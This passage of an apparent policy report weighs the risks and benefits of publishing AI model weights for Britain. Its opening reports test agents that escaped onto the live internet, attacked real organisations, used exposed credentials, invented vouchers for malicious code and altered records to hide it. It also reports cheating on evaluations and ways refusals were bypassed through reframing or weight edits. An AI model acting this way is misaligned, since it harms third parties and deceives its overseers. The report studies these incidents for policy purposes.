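Mondaq (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI later found the models had also used exposed login credentials on other public services. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet, not to a deliberate escape.

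Within weeks AISI disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

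The test conditions explain much of this. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents what they could do online. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in those circumstances. Most of the 19 actions came from one line of activity, and some agents reused accounts that another had left behind, so the actions were not independent. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

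Another case was more clearly an accident. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told a model it had no internet access when it did. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

However, poor test design does not explain everything AISI saw, because some agents broke the limits set for them even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In simulations it published in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Even where the people who set up the tests were at fault, that is not very reassuring. If specialists in AI safety can leave a connection open or write a faulty instruction, ordinary businesses will do so too, though usually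 with the developers' filters switched on.

The incidents also fall far short of the worst fears about loss of control. AISI believes that its agents were trying to complete the task it had set, by means it had not anticipated, and does not suggest in its report that they had plans of their own. AISI contained the agents within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The incidents are at most indirect evidence for Burnham's larger worry, that AI will build its own successors without human control. But they show that operators can fail to notice what their agents are doing, which would make any more serious failure harder to stop.

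### Why release rules would have missed these incidents

All these models were closed, and some were unreleased, so a law on publishing weights would not have covered them. A law requiring safety tests before any public release would not have prevented the incidents either, because they happened during testing. It might cause more incidents by increasing testing, unless it also set standards for how testers contain and monitor the models.

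Those standards might include remedies like AISI's own. It is restricting its agents' internet access, introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. None of these measures depends on whether the developer later releases the model.

Release rules would still matter for misuse. AISI could shut down its agents because it ran them on its own machines, but it could not shut down copies of an open-weight model running elsewhere.

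### Can we trust the people raising the alarm?

Developers are a major source of alarming claims about AI, and they have a commercial interest in some of them. A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Large developers may also welcome expensive safety rules if smaller rivals would struggle to comply. OpenAI's statement that Astra had crossed its critical threshold therefore deserves less weight than a test by an evaluator with no commercial interest in the result. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, which makes it a partial check on the claim.

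AISI does not sell models, but its funding depends on ministers taking the risks seriously. Its record suggests that this incentive has not determined its findings. It published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, they reported that it was significantly weaker than the leading closed models. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven (CAISI, 2026).

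Developers also have reasons to keep quiet, because admitting that a model broke into another company's systems invites lawsuits, investigations and new rules. Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and no UK law specific to AI developers required either company to report its findings. The public record may therefore exaggerate the models' abilities and omit some of the incidents they have caused.

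## How much danger does publishing a model's weights add?

Someone planning a cyber attack can already download hacking tools, trick a closed model into helping, or use an older open-weight model. Publishing a new model's weights makes the public less safe only if it lets people do harm that was impossible or harder with what they already had. Researchers call that extra danger the marginal risk of the release.

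Publishing a model's weights probably now adds significantly to the risk from cyber attacks, though nobody has measured this well. Open-weight models match the hacking ability of the best closed models roughly four to seven months later, without the closed developers' controls. Nobody has shown that any release has added much to the risk from biological weapons, and the main reason for caution there is that a developer cannot take the weights back.

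### How to assess marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing how much danger a release adds. An assessor names a specific threat, then establishes how far people could already carry it out and which defences already limit it. The assessor then looks for evidence of what the release would add, considers how easily society could defend itself against that addition, and states the assumptions made.

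Suppose a gang wants to break into a British company and steal its customers' data. Without the new model, the gang could use Metasploit, a free collection of hacking tools, along with any AI model it can already get. The company's defences include software updates and perhaps staff who watch the network. If the gang uses a closed model, the developer might also notice and close the gang's account. Publishing the new model's weights adds risk if it makes the gang more likely to succeed, or if it lets other gangs attempt attacks they couldn't before. If the gang would have got in with a stolen password anyway, publishing the weights added nothing to that attack, however good the model is at hacking.

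Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to existing research on cyber attacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was. NTIA, the US government agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, reached a similar view that year in *Public Safety*. It called the marginal risk for cyber attacks unclear and thought it would vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar deception. It also said that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet did.

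Those findings were reasonable for the models of 2024, but they are a poor guide to models that can finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

The method also has a weakness when governments use it to judge one release at a time. Each published model adds to what people can already do, so a slightly better one always seems to add little. Publicly available models could go from harmless to dangerous without any single release looking significant. For example, when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025, it thought the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not advance the frontier, partly because another open-weight model already performed about as well. That was probably true, but the next developer could use gpt-oss to make the same argument for its own model. Comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, as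 well as with the latest models, would reveal the cumulative change.

People also disagree about whether to count closed models' abilities as already available to the public. If anyone can buy access to a closed model, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds danger only by removing the developer's controls. If only vetted organisations can use the closed model, as was the case with Mythos Preview, publishing an equally capable model's weights also gives everyone else its abilities.

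### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers estimate the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's own estimates, most of which use an index combining many tests of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has measured the lag in both general ability and hacking. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), with closed American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* and Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) report CAISI's other estimates.

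| Estimate | Date | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | The best available | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | Tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best available since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
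| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, via Kumari | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's comparison is the most useful for British policy, because AISI explains the method and its limits. AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep security expertise, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

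The open-weight models did worse on long attacks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

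The estimates differ partly because models are stronger in some areas than in others. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's general measure and five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. Developers can also train their models to do well on published tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Ministers who hear that open models are "four months behind" should therefore ask which capabilities were tested.

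A model that lags in ability can also be much cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker with a fixed budget could run the cheaper model about 45 times as often. For attacks on thousands of poorly protected organisations, that may matter more than being a few months behind.

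### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with similar hacking ability could appear between August and November. AISI describes such a lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that its estimates cannot predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

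Some defenders used the time well. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a consortium called Project Glasswing. Its dozens of members, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model to find flaws in their software before attackers did, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

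But a fix protects people only once they have installed it, and until then it can help attackers. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who has not updated. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done the same kind of work for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A British hospital outside Project Glasswing benefits from the preparation time only if its suppliers find and fix the flaws and its own staff install the updates quickly.

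Open-weight models arrived roughly when predicted. The earliest candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, compared with three of 10 for Mythos Preview in April. According to CAISI, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, slightly before the predicted period began. One success in 10 is weak evidence that the two models were equally good, but an attacker who can run a model repeatedly needs only one success.

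Z.ai then announced on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic later compared the model with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

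Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments become wary of open-weight models. But it gains nothing commercially by reporting that a free model nearly equals one it had considered too dangerous to release. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag also supports Anthropic's result.

Other tests make GLM-5.3 look further behind. Z.ai reported that its model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Baptista and Chen note that nobody has independently verified Z.ai's figures, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's shortcomings. Counting Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release in August would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

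Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once. Each attack had several interdependent stages. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, but it had begun to see similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. This suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by about eight months on long attacks.

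Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests that ask a model to find flaws in widely available code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had used code it remembered from training, which sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes confirmed what it had already found. A model that remembers the correct version of a program can spot what somebody has changed without being good at finding new flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so these tests may overstate the ability of both kinds of model and do not necessarily favour open-weight ones.

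Memory doesn't explain everything GLM-5.3 can do. Working with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Kumari writes that this took a day of the model's time and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. But the researcher was a specialist who knew when the model was on the right track.

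So the prediction was about right for building individual attacks and somewhat early for carrying out long ones reliably. If the same lag holds, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy, the harder network that AISI reported on in December 2026, would appear between April and July 2027. This estimate is rough because a few large releases determine the lag, and any of their developers could change its plans.

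AI-assisted attacks on British organisations rose in November, which fits the timing of these releases. But closed models improved over the same period, so the rise does not show how much danger the releases have added.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A closed developer that catches someone using its model to attack a company can close the account, look for others doing the same and warn the victim. Anthropic could report on a cyber espionage campaign that used its model Claude because the attackers relied on Anthropic's service. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects more such campaigns from people who run open-weight models privately with no safeguards. The models' developers would have no record of this misuse, so the small number of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for a closed model.

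If someone finds a new way to get dangerous answers from a closed model, its developer can patch it, but an attacker can keep the old version of a model whose weights have been published. According to Kumari, several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

Some controls remain for a while after publication. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so many people rent access from hosting companies, which can choose to monitor requests and ban customers. But a banned customer can move to a less careful host, or rent computers and run the model themselves without anyone seeing the requests. The need for expensive computers also soon disappears. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. By that measure, a person could run a model comparable to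 the original Mythos Preview at home by about April 2027.

Being unable to recall published weights matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. A developer that wrongly judges a hosted model to be safe can withdraw it when the evidence changes, but it cannot undo the same mistake with published weights. A published model may also become more dangerous after release as people fine-tune it, connect it to better tools or give it more computing time.

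Old weights become less useful for some purposes, though. Hackers who use a two-year-old model will face software that defenders have since repaired, partly with the help of newer models. Being unable to withdraw published weights therefore matters less for cyber security than it first seems, except for organisations that rarely update their systems. It matters more for biological weapons, because the knowledge needed to make a pathogen does not go out of date in the same way and a software update cannot protect people from infection. If a future trial finds that AI greatly helps novices in the laboratory, developers could restrict the closed models involved but not the open ones.

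Publication can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. NTIA reports that researchers found a way past the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Attackers who have the weights on their own computers can practise unnoticed as often as they like, then try any successful attack on a closed model. But security researchers can use the same access to find and report weaknesses.

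The last risk is accidents. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Closed models break rules too, as AISI's own agents had shown. But a business that runs an open-weight agent on its own computers has to notice such behaviour itself. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it cannot switch the agent off or know which businesses to warn.

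### Can safeguards survive publication?

Most current safeguards cannot be relied on once a model's weights are published. The main one left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can remove that cheaply. NTIA cites a 2023 study in which researchers did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, without making the model noticeably less capable. Özcan and colleagues add that people can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

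The problem persisted in GLM-5.3 in 2026, even though its developer had delayed publication to work on safety. The model refused an openly malicious request from Anthropic's researchers, but it engaged 64% of the time when they presented the request as authorised security work. The researchers then altered the weights, which cut refusals on two of three sets of harmful requests from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model kept most of its scientific ability. The way requests were presented may also explain why GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack exercises.

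Other developers' safeguards did no better. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 helped with hacking without objection. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). Their filter searched documents for terms associated with biological threats and used another AI model to judge the more doubtful ones. They then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered, and compared the models' knowledge. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

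The models trained on filtered data knew much less about biological threats and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, across 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after the main training. An attacker with enough suitable text and effort could still restore the knowledge, but a novice would struggle to find the text and know that it was right.

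However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who do not know what to look for. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. A larger model may work out the missing facts from the general biology it has learned, so the experiment could not show whether filtering would still work at that scale.

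A real case also shows that people can undo a developer's choice of training data. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the outer shells of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, so the episode wasn't dangerous in itself. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose comments NTIA quotes, took it as a sign that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability "is far from final".

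Filtering would be even harder to use against hacking. A model learns to find security flaws from the same code and technical writing it uses to learn programming, so a developer who removed that material would have a much worse product. The best evidence for a lasting safeguard concerns biology, where the marginal risk is least certain. There is no comparable evidence for cyber attacks, where open-weight models have improved most visibly.

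Since safeguards may not last, a developer can test what its model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model not to refuse and then tried to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to making a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security challenges in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed.

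The unaltered gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, so ordinary tests can be very misleading. The altered version answered long written questions well, but it was far worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It was also weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" level of danger. OpenAI concluded that it could publish gpt-oss.

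This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses, because it accounts for the likelihood that some users will remove the safeguards. OpenAI also has more money and expertise than almost any criminal group, so its researchers probably came close to the worst an attacker could have done at the time. But the company was judging its own product, and its conclusion applied to the models and training methods of August 2025. People can apply better methods to the same weights for years afterwards. The test also doesn't make a model safer, so if the altered version of a future model proved dangerous, the developer would have to change the model or not publish it.

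As of July 2026, AISI still thought that no approach guaranteed safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. For now, a government should assume that determined users can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model, and judge its release by what the model can do without them.

### People misuse closed models too

Defenders of open release reply that closed models have the same problem. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that criminals already trade stolen account keys and prompts that defeat safeguards. The espionage campaign that Anthropic described involved Anthropic's own closed model, and all the AI agents that attacked outside organisations during tests in 2026 ran on closed models. Restricting access to the most capable models may also achieve little when similar ones are on general sale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’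 cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If so, GLM-5.3 did not give the public a wholly new ability in August.

This reply is correct that the difference is one of degree, which rules out the simplest argument for restricting open release, that closed models are safe. The difference is still large, because the developer of a closed model can make misuse slower, riskier and more expensive. Someone using a stolen key can lose access, and a prompt that works today may fail next week. Anthropic reports that the methods that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not have the same effect on Claude. This is a company's claim about its own product, but part of it is true of any closed model, because users cannot alter weights they do not have.

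Criminals also seem to see a difference. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers were already discussing on Russian-language forums how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions don't show that any attacks succeeded, and the malware that researchers had traced to AI by then was still weak. But hackers would have less reason to look for another model if they had ready access to a closed one that did everything they wanted.

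Theft of a closed model's weights is closer to publication, because in both cases the developer cannot monitor use or recall copies. But a foreign intelligence agency that can steal weights from a leading developer probably has skilled hackers already, so the model may add little to what it can do, and the agency has good reason to keep the weights to itself. Publication gives the model to everyone, including people without hacking skills. If a thief put the weights online, the result would be the same as an open release, except that nobody would have assessed the risk or warned defenders beforehand.

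Keeping a model's weights private also does not keep its abilities exclusive for long. Competitors hire each other's researchers, learn from published work and train their own models on a closed model's answers (distillation). If a developer in Britain or the United States withholds a model's weights, a developer elsewhere may publish a similar model a few months later. Withholding the most advanced models may still give defenders those months, but withholding a model that only matches existing open-weight ones gives them almost no extra time.

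## What would be lost by restricting open release?

A broad restriction on open release would hurt researchers who need to look inside models, organisations that cannot send their data to a supplier, and companies too small to train their own model. It would also weaken one of Britain's few protections against losing access to foreign AI. Delaying the open release of only the most capable models would do much less harm, because smaller or older ones are good enough for most of these purposes.

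Defenders of open release deny that it conflicts with safety. Around the time of Sunak's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than 1,800 people signed an open letter, organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The two organisations have since held meetings to turn that claim into a programme of work. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe one in San Francisco in November 2024, attended by more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. They concluded that openness can make AI safer by letting outsiders check models and build their own safeguards, but admitted that defences for AI agents were still limited.

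Technology companies defended open release in a July 2026 letter to American policymakers, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organisations signed it, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, though Anthropic did not. The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of a model's weights by publishing them, but thought prohibition was the wrong response. Many of them stand to gain from open release. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Özcan and colleagues note that a developer may publish a model to raise demand for its other products.

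### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They record which parts of the model become active as it processes a prompt, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can do this only on models whose weights are available, because customers of a hosted service see only the text it returns.

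François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google researchers built for the open-weight model Gemma 2. The tools separate the model's internal activity into features that people may be able to recognise. Other researchers adjust a model's internal activity directly, which raised one model's score by 18% on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Even more limited access helps, such as seeing the probability a model assigned to each answer. Some standard measures of a safety filter's accuracy require these probabilities, and the services through which developers used GPT-4 did not supply them.

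Published weights also stay the same. A developer can update or withdraw a hosted model halfway through a study, and nobody can then repeat the experiment.

A lot of good research could still be done without open release, because developers can give selected researchers access to a closed model's internals. But the developer would choose who studied its product and could end the arrangement if it disliked the results. Anthropic's researchers were able to alter GLM-5.3's weights and measure how quickly its refusals disappeared because the weights were public, but nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on Claude without the company's help.

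But much of this research doesn't need a frontier model. The experiment on filtering biological material out of training data used models with 6.9 billion weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* cites researchers who used Mistral 7B, a similarly small model, to cut the computing needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Small models are less useful for studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable ones, such as an agent covering its tracks during a long hacking task.

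### Running a model on one's own machines

To use a hosted model on patients' notes, a hospital has to send them to the supplier. The supplier may promise not to keep them, but the hospital has to trust that promise. With an open-weight model, the hospital can process the notes on its own machines, even without an internet connection.

A few British organisations already work this way. First Light Fusion, a fusion energy company in Oxford, tested an AI model on computers it keeps disconnected from outside networks. It later bought a coding assistant for the same system from Locai Labs, a British start-up that adapts open-weight models trained elsewhere. The purchase includes two rounds of retraining a year to keep the assistant up to date with First Light's research. Locai also sells a machine for offices that runs a 25-billion-weight coding model based on one of Nvidia's open-weight models,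 according to SecurityBrief UK.

A closed developer could meet some of this demand by licensing its model to a host the customer trusts. But the customer would still depend on the licence, and the developer might refuse to install its most valuable weights on private premises.

For the most sensitive work, open weights may not be enough. Locai's chief executive, James Drayson, says that national security customers need to trace everything a model learned from, and most developers who publish weights do not publish their training data. Locai is therefore training models with 30 to 250 billion weights from scratch for these customers, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026). OpenUK campaigns for open technology and supported Meta's launch of Llama 2, so its report is a good guide to what British supporters of openness think, but less useful as a neutral assessment.

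### Competition and adaptation

A company that builds on published weights avoids most of the cost of training a model. Drayson says British companies cannot compete with American or Chinese ones at training models from scratch. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers and accountants, built its Thomson model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, using techniques it developed with Imperial College London. Imperial's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* puts the development cost at a fraction of the billions spent on the leading models. Running costs can also be much lower, and the price difference AISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 benefits small businesses as much as hackers.

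Open weights also let people build things that a large developer has little reason to build. Locai wanted a model that spoke good Welsh, but there were few if any collections of Welsh conversations to train it on, so Locai used translated subtitles to generate some. The first attempt improved the model's Welsh but cut its scores in mathematics, science and safety by around 50%. Locai then mixed the new material with text the model had generated itself, which helped preserve its existing abilities. The first attempt also shows how someone with good intentions can damage a model's safeguards.

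Open release has done less for competition between developers. In *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, Stasenko (2026) points out that nearly all capable open-weight models are corporate releases under permissive licences. Stasenko runs the AI company Pleias and makes this criticism as a supporter of more openness. Volunteers could write open-source software on their own laptops, but training a frontier model takes far more computing power, so they depend on a few companies continuing to publish theirs.

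Businesses have also been cautious about adopting open AI. OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, said in 2025 that they were adopting it more slowly than closed AI, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenUK Public Good AI report 2025, good (could do better)* (2025). She compared this to companies' early wariness of open-source software. But in a survey by the investment firm a16z that François and colleagues cite, 46% of leaders at the largest American companies strongly preferred open models.

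### Does scrutiny make open models safer?

Supporters of openness often argue from the history of software. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, so more people look for its faults, and users benefit when somebody fixes them. Officials at CISA, the American cyber defence agency, wrote in 2024 that security specialists generally think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. Drayson makes a similar argument about AI, complaining that nobody outside a closed developer audits its models.

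The comparison with ordinary software is weaker for model weights. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading billions of numbers. Repairs also achieve less, because an attacker can keep using an unrepaired copy of the model. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* draws a similar distinction between open weights and ordinary software, which community review generally makes more secure. Scrutiny of open weights is therefore more useful for finding out what a model can do than for making it safer.

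The case for giving defenders the models is stronger. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor, helps maintain Docker and OCaml, open-source software that many other programs depend on. People regularly send him reports of security flaws. In June 2026 he lost access to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and could no longer scan the code for flaws before others found them. He switched to DeepSeek, whose weights he could run locally, although he found it very expensive.

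Developers of closed models can help defenders by giving them early access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Such programmes probably reach the most important companies, but they can easily miss a university researcher whose code those companies all use. Open release gives everyone access, including both that researcher and attackers.

### The fear of concentrated power

If a few companies control all the most capable AI models, they decide who can use them, at what price and for what purposes. A government could then control everyone else's access by pressuring only those companies. Microsoft and the other signatories add that a few closed models would be single points of failure, since a fault or break-in at one company could affect everybody who relied on it.

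Some people in the British government share this concern. In *Open Source AI Builder Pack*, a post for the government's in-house AI team, Alford (2026) complained that people too often present AI as something "built in a few places, by a few companies", with everyone else left to adapt.

Publishing weights spreads the power to use a model much more widely than the power to make the next one. Because open release also gives power to criminals, competition law or independent inspection would be a better way to restrain large companies, if either worked. But those remedies depend on a government that is willing and able to use them. Restricting release would also give more power to whoever decided which models people could download, so supporters of openness have reason to ask how a court or Parliament could check that decision.

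### Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers

Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose AI of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Most British organisations therefore use frontier AI on terms that a foreign company sets and a foreign government can change.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own overseas staff, and that the company withdrew both models from all customers worldwide. The models had launched only days earlier, but British firms were already building on Fable 5. The US government lifted the restriction for Britain within about a month. Drayson told OpenUK that a previously hypothetical worry now had a precedent.

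In the second case, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give the UK government's AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the effect. AISI can test a model without anyone's permission once its weights are public.

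A foreign government cannot switch off a copy that a British organisation already holds on its own computers. That makes open weights a useful hedge, though it has several gaps:

- The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Madhavapeddy accepts that moving to DeepSeek "does trade one dependency for another", because he will need a supplier for the next version too. George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also regards dependence on Chinese AI as a risk, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*.
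- The models need powerful computers. Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, told parliamentarians that foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the computing infrastructure on British soil (University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world’s most advanced AI* (2026)). An American order could reach those companies as well.
- Open-weight models lag the frontier, so a company that has to switch loses some capability.

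Downloaded open weights would keep a hospital's records assistant running during a dispute with Washington, but they wouldn't keep Britain at the frontier of AI. This protection depends much more on what foreign developers publish than on any rule for British ones. A law that stopped British organisations downloading foreign weights would damage it most, and an international agreement to restrict releases could have a similar effect. Conditions on British publishers alone would hardly affect it.

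### What the government backs and builds

Ministers have praised openness. Narayan said at London Tech Week in June 2026 that "Britain has always chosen to open up new technologies, not close them down." *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), from the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), announced mentoring, an advisory board of ten young developers, and computing time worth just over £500,000 for open-source projects. The winning projects included a tool for finding Londoners' nearest library or toilet and one for spotting patients the NHS had lost track of on waiting lists.

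Narayan's examples of British openness were the World Wide Web and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither is a general-purpose model, and we can't tell from them whether he would let a developer publish the weights of a system as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Later that month the government gave Oxford and University College London £60 million over six years for two AI labs, according to Neowin's *UK funds £60M AI labs to challenge US tech dominance*. UKRI, the labs' public funder, wants them to develop "open-source UK technology" and reduce dependence on large suppliers. The money comes from a four-year, £1.6 billion research strategy (DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* (2026)).

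The government's largest programme for British AI companies is less committed to openness. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, about a thousand times the value of the computing time for open-source projects. One company it supports, Cosine, is training Lumen Sovereign, a frontier coding model that Hazell expected in late 2026. The model is Britain's main attempt to build its own alternative to foreign closed models, but OpenUK reports that a member of Cosine's founding team has indicated it will not be open source.

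It is hard to tell how much the government itself relies on open weights. Meta paid for ten fellows to work in the public sector with its Llama models, and the government's AI team recruited university experts to build open-source tools for services from education to policing. In January 2026, DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), stated that 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities were using Minute, which summarises meetings, and that the department had built Extract to turn planning documents into data. The report does not name the models behind either tool or mention open source.

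### Measured and inferred benefits

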